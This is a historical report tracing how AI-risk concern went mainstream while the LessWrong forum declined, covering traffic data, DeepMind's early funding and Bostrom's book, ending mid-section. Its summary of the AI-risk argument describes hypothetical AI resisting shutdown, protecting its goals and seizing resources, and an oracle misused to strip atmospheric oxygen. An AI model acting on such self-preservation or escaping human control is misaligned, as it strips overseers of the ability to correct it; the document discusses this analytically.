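# How AI Risk Became a Mainstream Concern While LessWrong Declined, 2013 to 2017

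## LessWrong, the AI risk argument and the question in dispute

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about human reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded in 2009. Much of the modern argument about AI risk took shape there. In this report, AI risk means the danger that AI systems more capable than people escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The people and groups that gathered around the site and related blogs, online and in person, became known as the rationalist community.

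In 2014 and 2015 AI risk, the LessWrong community's central idea, reached a far larger public. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI publicly, leading AI researchers signed an open letter, and Musk and Sam Altman backed a new laboratory, OpenAI. Over the same years the community's central meeting place, the LessWrong forum, declined. According to the site's own wiki, activity peaked in 2011–13 and hit its low point in 2016–17. From roughly 2013 to 2017 its writers and readers moved to personal blogs, social media, in-person groups and organisations. People who know the history well disagree about whether the forum's decline had any effect on the spread of concern about AI risk.

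### From a mailing list to a forum

LessWrong began as a way to recruit AI safety researchers. In 2000 Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "friendly" meant that the system's goals would be good for people. Yudkowsky also ran SL4, a mailing list for people interested in transhumanism, the project of extending human abilities through technology, but the discussions exasperated him. According to the LessWrong wiki, he tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. He then withdrew to work on AI safety alone, and made less progress than he had hoped. He therefore decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research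 required, until a self-sustaining culture could keep producing researchers while he returned to the technical work.

Yudkowsky gave much the same account in 2011. He said he had spent years trying to get other people involved before he realised that he had to explain the basics first. Saving the world through AI research could not compete with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience knew about ideas such as scope insensitivity, the habit of caring about as much for a few victims as for a million. This habit makes it hard to interest people in AI risk, because the possible harm is enormous but has no precedent or identifiable victims. He added that the Singularity Institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people since he started teaching. He gave no figures and was hardly a neutral judge, but the remark leaves little doubt that he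 taught in order to get people involved.

He did most of it at first on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, people commonly trace the whole genre of rationalist writing, with its "outsized influence in Silicon Valley", to that blog's comments section. Yudkowsky posted essays there day after day, on cognitive bias, probability, evolution and the nature of minds. In early 2009 he used these essays, which readers know as the Sequences, as the opening stock of a new site, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog. (The wiki puts the launch in February; Scott Alexander, one of the new forum's leading authors, put it at about 5 March in *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014).)

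On the new site any member could post, and readers voted posts and comments up or down. An early member argued in *Yes, a blog* that voting sped up the slow process by which good ideas survive and bad ones drop out, and that the Sequences gave strangers enough shared background to argue productively from the start. One commenter replied that nearly every group in history has thought itself the best and had anecdotes to prove it. His objection also applies to claims about the forum's influence, many of which come from people who wrote there.

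### The argument

The AI risk argument starts from the claim that machines could come to think far better than people do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the speed of neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second and carry signals at about 150 metres a second. He reasoned that it ought to be possible to build a mind that runs a million times faster than a brain, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. The British mathematician I. J. Good had pointed out in 1965 that sufficiently intelligent machines could improve their own design, and that the improved machines could do the same again. He called this an intelligence explosion.

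Such a machine would not necessarily share human goals. In this argument, intelligence means skill at reaching goals, and that skill can go with almost any goal. The standard example, from a paper that Bostrom published in 2003, is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which would turn whatever it could reach into paperclips or the means of making them. It would do so without hostility and without reconsidering its goal, because its designers specified the wrong one. This separates the argument from the older story of the robot revolt, and also from the version in the legal scholar Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), in which machines become self-aware, rethink their goals and refuse to take orders from a stupider species.

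The next step in the argument is that systems with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same few things. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set this out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later defended the idea, calling it instrumental convergence. Suppose the paperclip system expects to make a billion more paperclips if it keeps running and none if its owners switch it off. It will then prefer plans that keep it running, even if it has no fear of death. More energy, money and computing power would let it make more paperclips, so it also has a reason to acquire those.

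It also has a reason to protect the goal itself. Yudkowsky's example was Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. Yudkowsky conceded in 2011 that he could not prove this informal point. He said the existing mathematics of rational choice went into infinite loops when he tried to describe an agent that rewrites the part of itself that does the rewriting.

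If this argument is right, designers have to solve the problem of control before a system becomes powerful, because a powerful system with the wrong goal would have both a motive to stop people from correcting it and the means to do so. The urgency depends on how quickly AI improves. In a hard takeoff, a very fast change from modest to far superhuman AI, people would have little time to correct a mistake. In a slow takeoff, they could learn from watching weaker systems misbehave. Hanson argued against Yudkowsky on this point at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Critics can also dispute earlier steps in the argument. Showing that a capable system could have a terrible goal does not show that it probably will, and it is an open question whether real AI systems will pursue one goal without limit, as the paperclip system does.

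Several of these parts are older than the forum. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that were given badly specified purposes and that their makers could not easily interrupt. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom published his paperclip example in 2003, six years before LessWrong began. Someone who warned of an intelligence explosion in 2014 could have got the idea without reading Yudkowsky. The community could more plausibly claim to have combined the parts into an argument for starting technical work immediately, and to have found people willing to do it.

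### The organisations around the forum

The Singularity Institute gave up its aim of building a friendly AI as fast as possible and turned to the risks of an unfriendly one. It sold the "Singularity" name in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI is based in Berkeley, California. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, which Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024, studied AI and other threats to humanity's survival.

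Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It shares many members with the rationalist community. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents described themselves as effective altruists. Alexander started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013, partly to write about politics, which LessWrong discouraged. Many of the forum's readers followed him there.

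### Four answers

In November 2016, Anna Salamon argued in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* that fragmentation had reduced the community's influence. Salamon worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley non-profit that teaches reasoning in workshops. She credited the new respectability of AI risk largely to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who were active around 2008, with help from the communities that grew up around them. But she thought the community had since lost the single conversation in which people could build on each other's arguments, and that it needed one again.

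The strongest version of this claim is that the forum supplied good arguments and people who could make them. The people who persuaded donors and scientists in 2014 had spent years having their arguments criticized in public. Without a place for that, later arguments would be weaker and fewer newcomers would learn to make them, though the damage might not show for some time. A scattered community would also find it harder to agree on what to ask for when a billionaire offered to help. But the successes Salamon listed came while people were leaving the forum, so defenders of this view have to argue either that the harm was delayed or that a larger success would have come if the forum had stayed active.

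Others can read the same dates as a handover from LessWrong to the institutes. No single essay seems to make the case for this view as Salamon's does for hers, but the LessWrong wiki supplies most of the material. According to its history, many core members stopped posting around 2013 because they had other things to do. The community in the San Francisco Bay Area was growing, MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to concentrate on research, and the Center for Applied Rationality was developing its methods mostly offline. This is close to what Yudkowsky had planned, since the teaching was meant to last only until the culture could sustain itself. By 2013 the AI risk argument had the backing of an institute in Berkeley, another at Oxford, and rich donors. The *Timeline of AI safety* names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the period before 2013. Donors could fund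 an institute, and journalists could call an Oxford professor, without reading the forum. On this view, LessWrong's decline mattered little because influence no longer depended on it. The view doesn't explain where the institutes would find new staff and ideas.

A more optimistic reading is that dispersal helped, because people and ideas spread further without the forum's reputation. That reputation had suffered badly from an episode in 2010, when a user named Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for five years, and the ban made "Roko's basilisk" famous. In the replies to Salamon's post, one commenter compared LessWrong to MySpace, as a once-cool name that could not recover, and mentioned the basilisk as one of LessWrong's painful associations. Another disliked telling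 people about a Center for Applied Rationality workshop, for fear that they would think of "those basilisk people".

The first of these commenters also pointed out that Slate Star Codex now dwarfed LessWrong, that the political news site RealClearPolitics had linked to it from its front page, and that strong writers like their independence. The blog's size and the link are decent evidence of its reach but weaker evidence of its influence on AI risk, since a reader who came for an essay on politics may never have thought about AI. In the same thread, one longtime member doubted that the basilisk was LessWrong's main trouble and blamed an influx of newcomers who had not read the Sequences.

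The most deflationary answer is that the community was marginal throughout. Wiener and Good had made the central points by the mid-1960s. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the intelligence explosion in 1993, the computer scientist Bill Joy published his alarm in *Wired* in 2000, and a 2013 post on MIRI's own blog described Posner's analysis as apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. When Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell defended the concern in 2016, they cited Wiener. On this account, rich and well-connected people started to worry because the technology had changed by 2014, and they would have done so without LessWrong. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to produce startling results, most visibly in an image-recognition contest in 2012, and the people who followed these results talked to one another.

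This explanation accounts for the timing better than its rivals do, but it explains the content of the worry and the people involved less well. Fifty years of warnings from eminent scientists had produced no field of research and almost no funding. The elite networks also partly overlapped with the community. Thiel and Tallinn, for example, were both funding AI safety work while it was still closely tied to transhumanism.

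### Four questions for each case

More than one of these answers can be true, each for different events, so general impressions will not settle the matter. For example, a donation may have come about entirely through an old friendship, while a technical paper from the same year took its main idea from a forum thread. The same questions therefore have to be asked about each case.

1. What came from the community? Influence means an argument, a term, a person or a sum of money that one can trace from the community to someone who acted on it. A resemblance between two arguments is not enough, given how old some of the arguments are.
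2. By which channel did it travel? The channel might be a forum post, a book, a meeting, a personal acquaintance, a grant or a hire.
3. When did that channel form? If it was in place before 2013, fragmentation cannot have created it. If it formed later, and away from the forum, dispersal at least did not prevent it and may have helped.
4. What would have gone differently with a busy forum? This calls for a judgement about something that never happened, and the answer can only be as good as the answers to the other three.

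The fourth question also has to correct for a bias in the choice of cases. Books, conferences and new laboratories leave records, and somebody can usually say who introduced whom. There is no such record of researchers who never heard of AI risk because there was no active forum where they might have come across it. If fragmentation mainly did harm this way, a study of successes will tend to understate the harm.

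## How far and when LessWrong's activity fell, 2011 to 2017

People arguing over LessWrong's decline assume, roughly correctly, that the forum emptied while AI risk was becoming famous. But the order of events within those few years matters, because if the forum was still busy when Bostrom's book and the open letter appeared, its later collapse cannot have hurt either.

At the time, members had to judge the decline mostly from their own impressions. The site's public visitor counter disappeared in November 2013 because of problems with it. A user then asked for newer figures in *[QUESTION]: LessWrong web traffic data?* and later reported that he had never found any.

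*LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, written by Issa Rice and published in 2017, dates the start of a general decline to early 2012. Over the full period, Google Analytics, a service that counts visits to websites, recorded 52.2 million pageviews (one person loading one page) and 19.7 million sessions (one visit, which can include many pages). Vipul Naik, a LessWrong member, got the daily counts from another member and paid Rice to write them up.

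Rice, in *LessWrong analytics post*, also published the raw daily counts. Averaged over each year and rounded, they come out as follows.

| Year | Pageviews a day | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 14,400 | |
| 2011 | 22,900 | +59% |
| 2012 | 27,600 | +20% |
| 2013 | 23,500 | −15% |
| 2014 | 19,800 | −16% |
| 2015 | 17,100 | −14% |
| 2016 | 11,200 | −34% |

The busiest month was April 2012, with about 32,400 pageviews a day. By June 2016, the quietest month since 2009, the figure was about 9,500, which is a fall of 71%. (According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, the site had "over 15,000 pageviews a day" at its peak. That is far too low, since the average over the whole eight years was about 18,000.)

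These numbers are approximate because Google Analytics uses a sample when a site has many sessions. Single-day counts can also be misleading. The busiest day in the file, with 56,958 pageviews, was 20 July 2014, more than two years into the decline. That day had about 33,000 sessions, more than three times the usual number, averaging fewer than two pages each. Most of those visitors were probably strangers following a link.

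### Readers from search engines

Strangers made up much of the audience on ordinary days too. The most-viewed posts include "How to Be Happy", "How to Beat Procrastination" and "The Best Textbooks on Every Subject". The most viewed of all, "Don't Get Offended", had 681,000 pageviews but only 32 net upvotes from members. One commenter noted that it seemed to rank highly on Google for its own title. A post about the pass marks for American school exams had 107,000 pageviews and four net upvotes. None of the twenty most-viewed posts is mainly about AI risk, so total traffic is a poor guide to how many people were reading the site's arguments about it.

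The raw file also records about 426,000 pageviews for the happiness post under its older web address. About 366,000 visits began there, and 89% of those visitors left without opening another page. The page listing the newest posts in the Discussion section had 2.4 million pageviews and, by contrast, only 28% of the people who started there left straight away.

Regular members probably left faster than the total fell. The average session dropped from about 3.0 pages in 2010 to 2.9 in 2012, 2.5 in 2014 and 1.9 in 2016. A reader following several arguments opens many more pages than one with a question about procrastination. At its low point in 2016, LessWrong still had about 5,800 sessions a day. That was 20% more than in 2010, but pageviews were 22% lower than in 2010.

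Naik was sceptical of claims that LessWrong was declining. Commenting on Rice's post, he said its pageviews and sessions had stayed 5 to 10 times higher than the Effective Altruism Forum's. In the year to September 2016 the gap in pageviews was even larger, with more than four million for LessWrong and about 346,000 for the Forum. But the Forum had only opened in September 2014, and LessWrong had years of old posts for search engines to find. The comparison shows that LessWrong was still a large website, but not that anyone was developing new arguments there.

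### Writers and commenters

*Data Analysis of LW*, published in 2019 by a member of the team that had relaunched the site, counts the people who posted, commented, voted or viewed a post each month. It covers only people who had logged in, though everyone else accounted for more than ten times as many views. Its author warned that he only half trusted his own analysis but thought the broad picture was right.

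In a reply to a reader, he said that most of the measures peaked around 2011 and then held steady or declined slowly until 2015. He called what followed "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". Shortly before the relaunch in late 2017, there were practically no first-time commenters. The relaunch brought the number of people posting each month back to about 75% of its historical level, but commenting never came close to recovering. The typical user visited on four or five days a month up to 2014, but on only two or three after the relaunch. He suspected that the old forum had partly served the purposes that Facebook and other social media serve now, which would explain why the chatter didn't come back with the essays.

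By early June 2014, a member had charted an earlier decline in the Discussion section, the less formal half of the site, in *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*. The number of posts had been falling since 2011, though the trend over the most recent year was less clear. The total karma that members gave out each month through votes on posts had fallen too, but average karma per post had stayed fairly steady, so the remaining voters liked the posts about as much as before. The member suspected that participation had dropped more steeply than visits. Rice's figures fit that suspicion, since pageviews kept growing until the spring of 2012, after posting had begun to fall.

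The two analyses are less at odds than they look, because the 2014 charts count posts and the 2019 graphs count people. If a writer goes from ten essays a month to one, the number of posts drops by nine but the number of people posting doesn't change. The 2019 graphs also include announcements of local meetups, which continued after many of the essayists had left. LessWrong could therefore have lost most of its best writers before 2015 while the number of active users fell only gradually.

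### Where the writers went

A commenter on the 2014 charts said where the core members who stopped posting around 2013 had gone. Some had their own blogs, like Alexander, and others talked on Facebook, Twitter and private mailing lists for people who had attended Center for Applied Rationality workshops. Some had joined neoreaction, an anti-democratic political movement active online. Many had moved to the Bay Area, where they shared houses and started companies. People who lived together had less need of a forum. One member wrote in late 2015 that she could discuss things with rationalists at a party or when her roommates came downstairs, without subjecting an essay to "increasingly noisy judgment" about whether it belonged on the site. Other members thought the main points about rationality had already been made, or blamed a user who had systematically downvoted people he disagreed with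 about politics.

Much of the conversation seems to have moved to Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. According to *Your Review*, an essay about his commenters, the number of comments per post there rose sharply in 2014 and 2015 and peaked in April 2016. That was two months before LessWrong's quietest month. The timing doesn't prove that the same people were commenting in both places, but Alexander's readers could easily follow him to his blog.

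A member who had watched LessWrong decline for about three years said it was frustrating to see Yudkowsky, Alexander and others leave, and even more frustrating that each of them then split their writing between blogs, Facebook, Reddit and Tumblr. He didn't think they were wrong to leave, but he found them harder to follow, usually with worse comment sections than LessWrong's.

By then people were writing about LessWrong as if it were already over. In the 2014 discussion, one member quoted a friend who had spent several months among the Bay Area rationalists and thought it best to treat the site as an archive. Another said that all his favourite writers had stopped posting there. But the member who quoted his friend had only recently become active, had found the site helpful, and wondered whether the older members had just got used to it.

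The mood was worse in December 2015, when a member published *LessWrong 2.0*, a proposal to either rebuild the site or close it to new posts. It quotes Alexander, who had written on Tumblr that the founding members had abandoned the site and that the remaining users, with a few exceptions, were "some kind of pack of unquiet spirits who have moved in to haunt it." Another user complained that the people in charge had given up on the site and hadn't changed anything in ages. A third noticed that only seven people had earned more than 100 karma in the previous 30 days, and that 58 was enough to rank among the top 15 contributors.

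Alexander's remark is funny and a little unfair. He had left to write elsewhere, and people who leave a place often think it went downhill afterwards. But the karma count also points to a decline, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The proposal's author leaned towards closing LessWrong and keeping it as an archive. He had also written to many of the prominent members who had left. All those who replied were unhappy that the site had faded and were interested in coming back if the others did too, which is some evidence that they hadn't simply outgrown it.

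### The decline beside the public events

Three of the main events in the spread of concern about AI risk can be set beside the traffic figures:

- **Mid-2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.** LessWrong had about 17,000 pageviews a day in June 2014, roughly half the figure for April 2012.
- **January 2015: the open letter.** Traffic had recovered to about 21,000 pageviews a day.
- **December 2015: the founding of OpenAI.** The figure was down to about 13,300.

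The book and the letter both came before the steep decline. Traffic rose until March 2015, when it reached about 23,000 pageviews a day, and then dropped by 59% in the fifteen months to June 2016. In the logged-in figures, the sharp decline also came after 2014. OpenAI was founded in the middle of this decline, the same month members were discussing whether to shut LessWrong down.

The busiest days of the early 2015 rise came in late February and early March, while Yudkowsky was publishing the final chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very popular fan fiction whose author's notes sent readers to LessWrong. Those chapters are a likelier cause of the rise than the open letter, which had come out weeks before. It is hard to see in the numbers that the new public interest in AI risk brought many people to the forum.

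The fall in readership and commenting after March 2015 came too late to change the book or the letter, but the departure of the main writers, which began around 2013, could have affected them. Any argument that fragmentation weakened the community's influence in 2014 has to rest on those departures and on what those writers would otherwise have written on the forum.

The success of efforts to promote concern about AI risk may also have contributed to LessWrong's decline. The 2015 proposal compares LessWrong to a booster rocket, which lifts its payload and then drops away. It argues that MIRI by then had solid funding and as much publicity as it wanted. Publicity in 2014 and 2015 may have given people less reason to save the site, but it came too late to explain why writers left in 2013. MIRI's growing support before then might explain why Yudkowsky left, but it is a weaker explanation for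 the departure of Alexander, who didn't work there and kept writing prolifically elsewhere.

Any quick damage from the loss of the forum would be easier to find in 2016 and 2017, because by then the writers, commenters and most regular readers had gone. Traffic rose at the end of 2016, from about 9,500 pageviews a day in October to 12,400 in December, after Salamon appealed for a shared forum in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. Rice considered the increase small beside the long decline, and the number of people posting did not recover until the relaunch in late 2017.

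## DeepMind's first investors, 2010 to 2014

DeepMind makes a good comparison with the later cases because it found its first investors while LessWrong was still growing. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014, and two years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. Two of DeepMind's early investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, were also important donors to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

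### An introduction at the Singularity Summit

The Singularity Summit, which Thiel helped pay for, was the Institute's annual conference on the future of AI. Hassabis spoke there in August 2010 on how neuroscience could guide the design of AGI, and his opening slide was the first public mention of DeepMind. According to the journalist Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the lecture was mostly an excuse to get the one minute he needed with Thiel.

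Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess at a party at Thiel's home. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) credits that conversation with winning DeepMind its first major investment. *Demis Hassabis*, DeepMind's page introducing a podcast interview with him, also mentions that his love of chess helped him raise money.

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind published in 2026, credits Legg and Yudkowsky with connecting Hassabis to Thiel. According to the Substack post *Book Review*, which summarises Mallaby's account, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that Yudkowsky "played a role" in introducing the founders to their first funder.

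These accounts are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and Hassabis could then have held Thiel's attention himself. But they don't show that Hassabis needed the introduction. He had planned for a year to meet Thiel and was speaking at Thiel's conference, so he might well have managed it alone.

Legg was the founder with real ties to the Singularity community. According to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, he had worked at WebMind, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and in 2008 he finished a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". The thesis won him a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*. He met Hassabis a year later at University College London. The LessWrong post *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

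### How Tallinn came to AI risk

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded Skype, became worried about AI by reading Yudkowsky. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports that in 2007 he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that superhuman AI would end human civilisation. Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 other articles and posts, so Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, sort them by date and format them for his iPhone. He then spent most of a year reading them.

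When he had finished, he emailed Yudkowsky to offer help. They met around 2009 at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000 and FHI more than $310,000. In 2012 he co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with nearly $200,000 of his own money, and he later co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

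This is an unusually clear case of a writer's arguments influencing an investor, but LessWrong contributed little to it. Tallinn was persuaded by one author's essays, which he read on his own. He found the first one two years before the forum opened, and had probably read most of the others by the time it did.

The forum does appear later, as a place to look things up. In May 2011 Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute by phone and email with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. They edited the exchange into a transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said the Institute's most important contribution "by far" was being the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits.

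Karnofsky wasn't convinced. He asked why a powerful AI couldn't just report what would happen if people took various actions, much as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial program with a goal. That program might repeatedly query the AI about which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Tallinn added that someone could also destroy the world by accident, through a bug or an ambiguous question, and linked to a LessWrong essay about wishes that go wrong. Karnofsky already knew the essay, but thought it applied to systems built to bring something about, not to one that only reports.

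So a donor and a sceptic both used LessWrong's archive in 2011, which let them quickly reach the point they disagreed on. They argued about it in private.

### What the two investors wanted

According to Hodson, Thiel said in a talk at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. He supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's initial £2 million. He also supported work on the dangers of AI, and according to Popular Science his foundation gave $1.6 million to what became MIRI. But there is little sign that he attached safety conditions to his investment in DeepMind.

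Tallinn's stake was much smaller, and he bought it later. He corrected a forum post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, which seemed to present the two men as equal backers from the start. He had not taken part in the first round, but his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company.

His motives are easier to connect to safety. He told Karnofsky that neuroscientists and AGI start-ups were most likely to make discoveries that would overtake the Institute's work. DeepMind was an AGI start-up run by a neuroscientist. He also said the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of only two to five. He wanted such groups to develop, among other things, "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began behaving abnormally.

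A 1% holding gives an investor almost no power to insist on any of this. But the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* lists Tallinn as a former director of DeepMind as well as an investor, so he had another way to be heard. It is much harder to establish what he asked for as a director. The safety terms that have become public come from the sale to Google.

Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument has reason to be uneasy about this. The community's contacts helped a company start building the technology the community feared, and the largest cheque came from someone who wanted that technology sooner. This counts as influence by the definition used here, but it isn't obviously a success for AI safety.

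### The ethics board

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. Accounts differ on how badly he needed a buyer. According to Hodson, DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games. The LessWrong *Book review*, drawing on Mallaby, describes uncomfortable funding constraints and a founder who was tired of raising money. In the reviewer's judgement, Google's credible promise of enough computing power was the main reason for the sale.

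A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It put any AGI that DeepMind might build under the control of an Ethics Board, so that Google could not simply take the technology. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) adds that the terms of the sale ruled out weapons use and called for independent oversight. If Hodson's source was right, Google conceded a remarkable amount for a buyer paying around $600 million.

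The public had no way of checking whether the ethics board worked. Google didn't confirm that the board existed when it announced the purchase, and people learned of it only through a leak to a technology news site. Three years later, The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* reported that DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. The newspaper had asked repeatedly and received one on-the-record answer.

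A safety board met at least once. The passages from Mallaby in *Book review* describe a meeting at SpaceX whose guests included Elon Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind and had tried to buy it himself. He and Hoffman both later backed OpenAI, a rival laboratory.

DeepMind's leaders later sought more independence from Google, proposing a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. According to Invezz's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (2021), Hassabis told employees in April 2021 that the talks had failed and that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. That board was very different from a panel that included all three founders. The attempt to gain independence also casts some doubt on the strength of the original agreement, because founders with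 firm legal control of their most important technology would have had less need to ask for more.

It is unclear whether the community deserves credit for the 2014 board. A contract about who will control an AGI that doesn't exist yet closely resembles the AI risk argument, which both Legg and Tallinn knew well. But according to *Book review*, the founder who pressed Google hardest for a board was Suleyman, whose concerns covered a wider range of medium and large risks. The community may well have contributed to the AGI clause, but that is a guess, because none of this shows whose idea the clause was.

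### Whether DeepMind needed these investors

A sceptic could reply that professional investors looking for improbable bets would have funded DeepMind without a referral from a philosopher of AI risk. Hassabis was an unusually attractive founder. At 13 he had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age. He had written *Theme Park*, a video game that sold 15 million copies, and had run his own game studio before publishing influential research on memory. Thiel was also not alone at his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, in wanting to invest. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) names Thiel's partner Luke Nosek as the deal's champion.

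Events after 2010 also support the sceptical view that DeepMind did not depend on its first investors. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream, and it continued without new money from him. By the time of the sale, Facebook was offering more than Google. Tallinn's fund had only 1%, so it could hardly have been essential.

That evidence is much weaker for the first £2 million. According to Mallaby, most people in 2010 regarded AI as a dead end, and Facebook's interest came three years later, too late to pay the first salaries. Hassabis knew his own prospects better than anyone, and he spent a year pursuing one billionaire, Thiel, who then provided 70% of the money.

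Even a delay could have hurt DeepMind. Hodson suggests that its greatest accomplishment may have been hiring the best researchers early. A company that started recruiting in 2012 or 2013, after deep learning had begun to produce striking results, would have had to compete with Google and Facebook for the same people. Hassabis would probably still have started a similar company, but it would most likely have come later and been weaker.

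### The forum and the private channels

Hassabis reached Thiel through a conference, a party and one or two acquaintances, and no step required anyone to have read a LessWrong thread. LessWrong was growing quickly when the two met, so its discussions should have directly influenced rich and powerful people then, if they ever did. Tallinn was persuaded through Yudkowsky's essays, an email and a long conversation in a bakery-café.

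Most of these connections also began before LessWrong. Legg's prize was for a thesis he finished in 2008, Tallinn had started reading in 2007, and Thiel spoke at the Summit the year LessWrong opened. LessWrong may have helped indirectly by making Yudkowsky better known and the Institute more attractive to supporters, as he believed it had. But Thiel already supported the Institute, and Hassabis was looking for him.

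DeepMind's case doesn't fit the view that influence passed from the forum to institutions around 2013, because the company met its first investors through an institute's conference and a few personal contacts. It also creates a problem for Salamon's view. The forum played only a small part in 2010, when it was thriving, so the use of private channels in 2014 and 2015 isn't by itself evidence of what was lost when it declined.

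A busier LessWrong after 2013 probably would not have saved the ethics board either. LessWrong users could have asked who sat on the board and what powers it had, but The Guardian asked the same questions for three years without getting answers. The loss of the Singularity Summit might have mattered more to a later founder in Hassabis's position. The Singularity Institute gave up the Summit when it sold its old name, and after that an unknown founder pitching an AGI company had to find another way to meet an investor like Thiel.

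## Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people could end up controlling the future, and that people would probably get only one chance to give them the right goals. LessWrong's regular readers already knew much of this argument. The influences on the book are easier to trace than the conversations behind DeepMind's first investment, because Bostrom cited his sources and thanked the people who helped him.

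### The people and papers behind the book

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) thanked 60 people for extensive discussions. They included community members Yudkowsky, Salamon, Hanson, Tallinn and Carl Shulman, who had written papers for the Singularity Institute. The list also included Musk, Hassabis, Legg, the philosopher Derek Parfit and the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Bostrom thanked eleven people for especially detailed comments, including Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI.

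Acknowledgments like these prove that people talked, but they don't show which ideas Bostrom took from whom. The bibliography is more specific. It lists nine works by Yudkowsky: five reports from his institute, two chapters in academic collections, a page on his own website and one blog post. Bostrom cited the blog post as coming from LessWrong, but Yudkowsky wrote it in December 2008, before the forum opened, while he was arguing with Hanson about takeoff speed. Bostrom may also have drawn on forum discussions that he read but never cited, since he admitted that his influences were "too many to fully document".

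Bostrom was still looking up statistics online in late October 2013, so he finished the text after LessWrong's main writers had begun to leave. But the forum's decline deprived him of little, because most of the community's work that he used was years old by then and he could talk directly to the people who wrote it.

### How fast machines might improve

Bostrom thought that I. J. Good might have been the first to describe an intelligence explosion, but Good's argument gives no reason to expect one to take days instead of decades. Yudkowsky discussed this question in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an academic collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people tend to put them at opposite ends. An AI could therefore improve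 for years while still seeming stupid, and then pass the whole human range in about a month.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both writing for MIRI, made a fuller case in another academic collection, arguing that human-level AI might lead "fairly rapidly" to machines more capable than humanity as a whole. Bostrom cited their chapter, quoted Yudkowsky's passage at length and drew the scale as a diagram. He then put the question of speed into a formula:

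> Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

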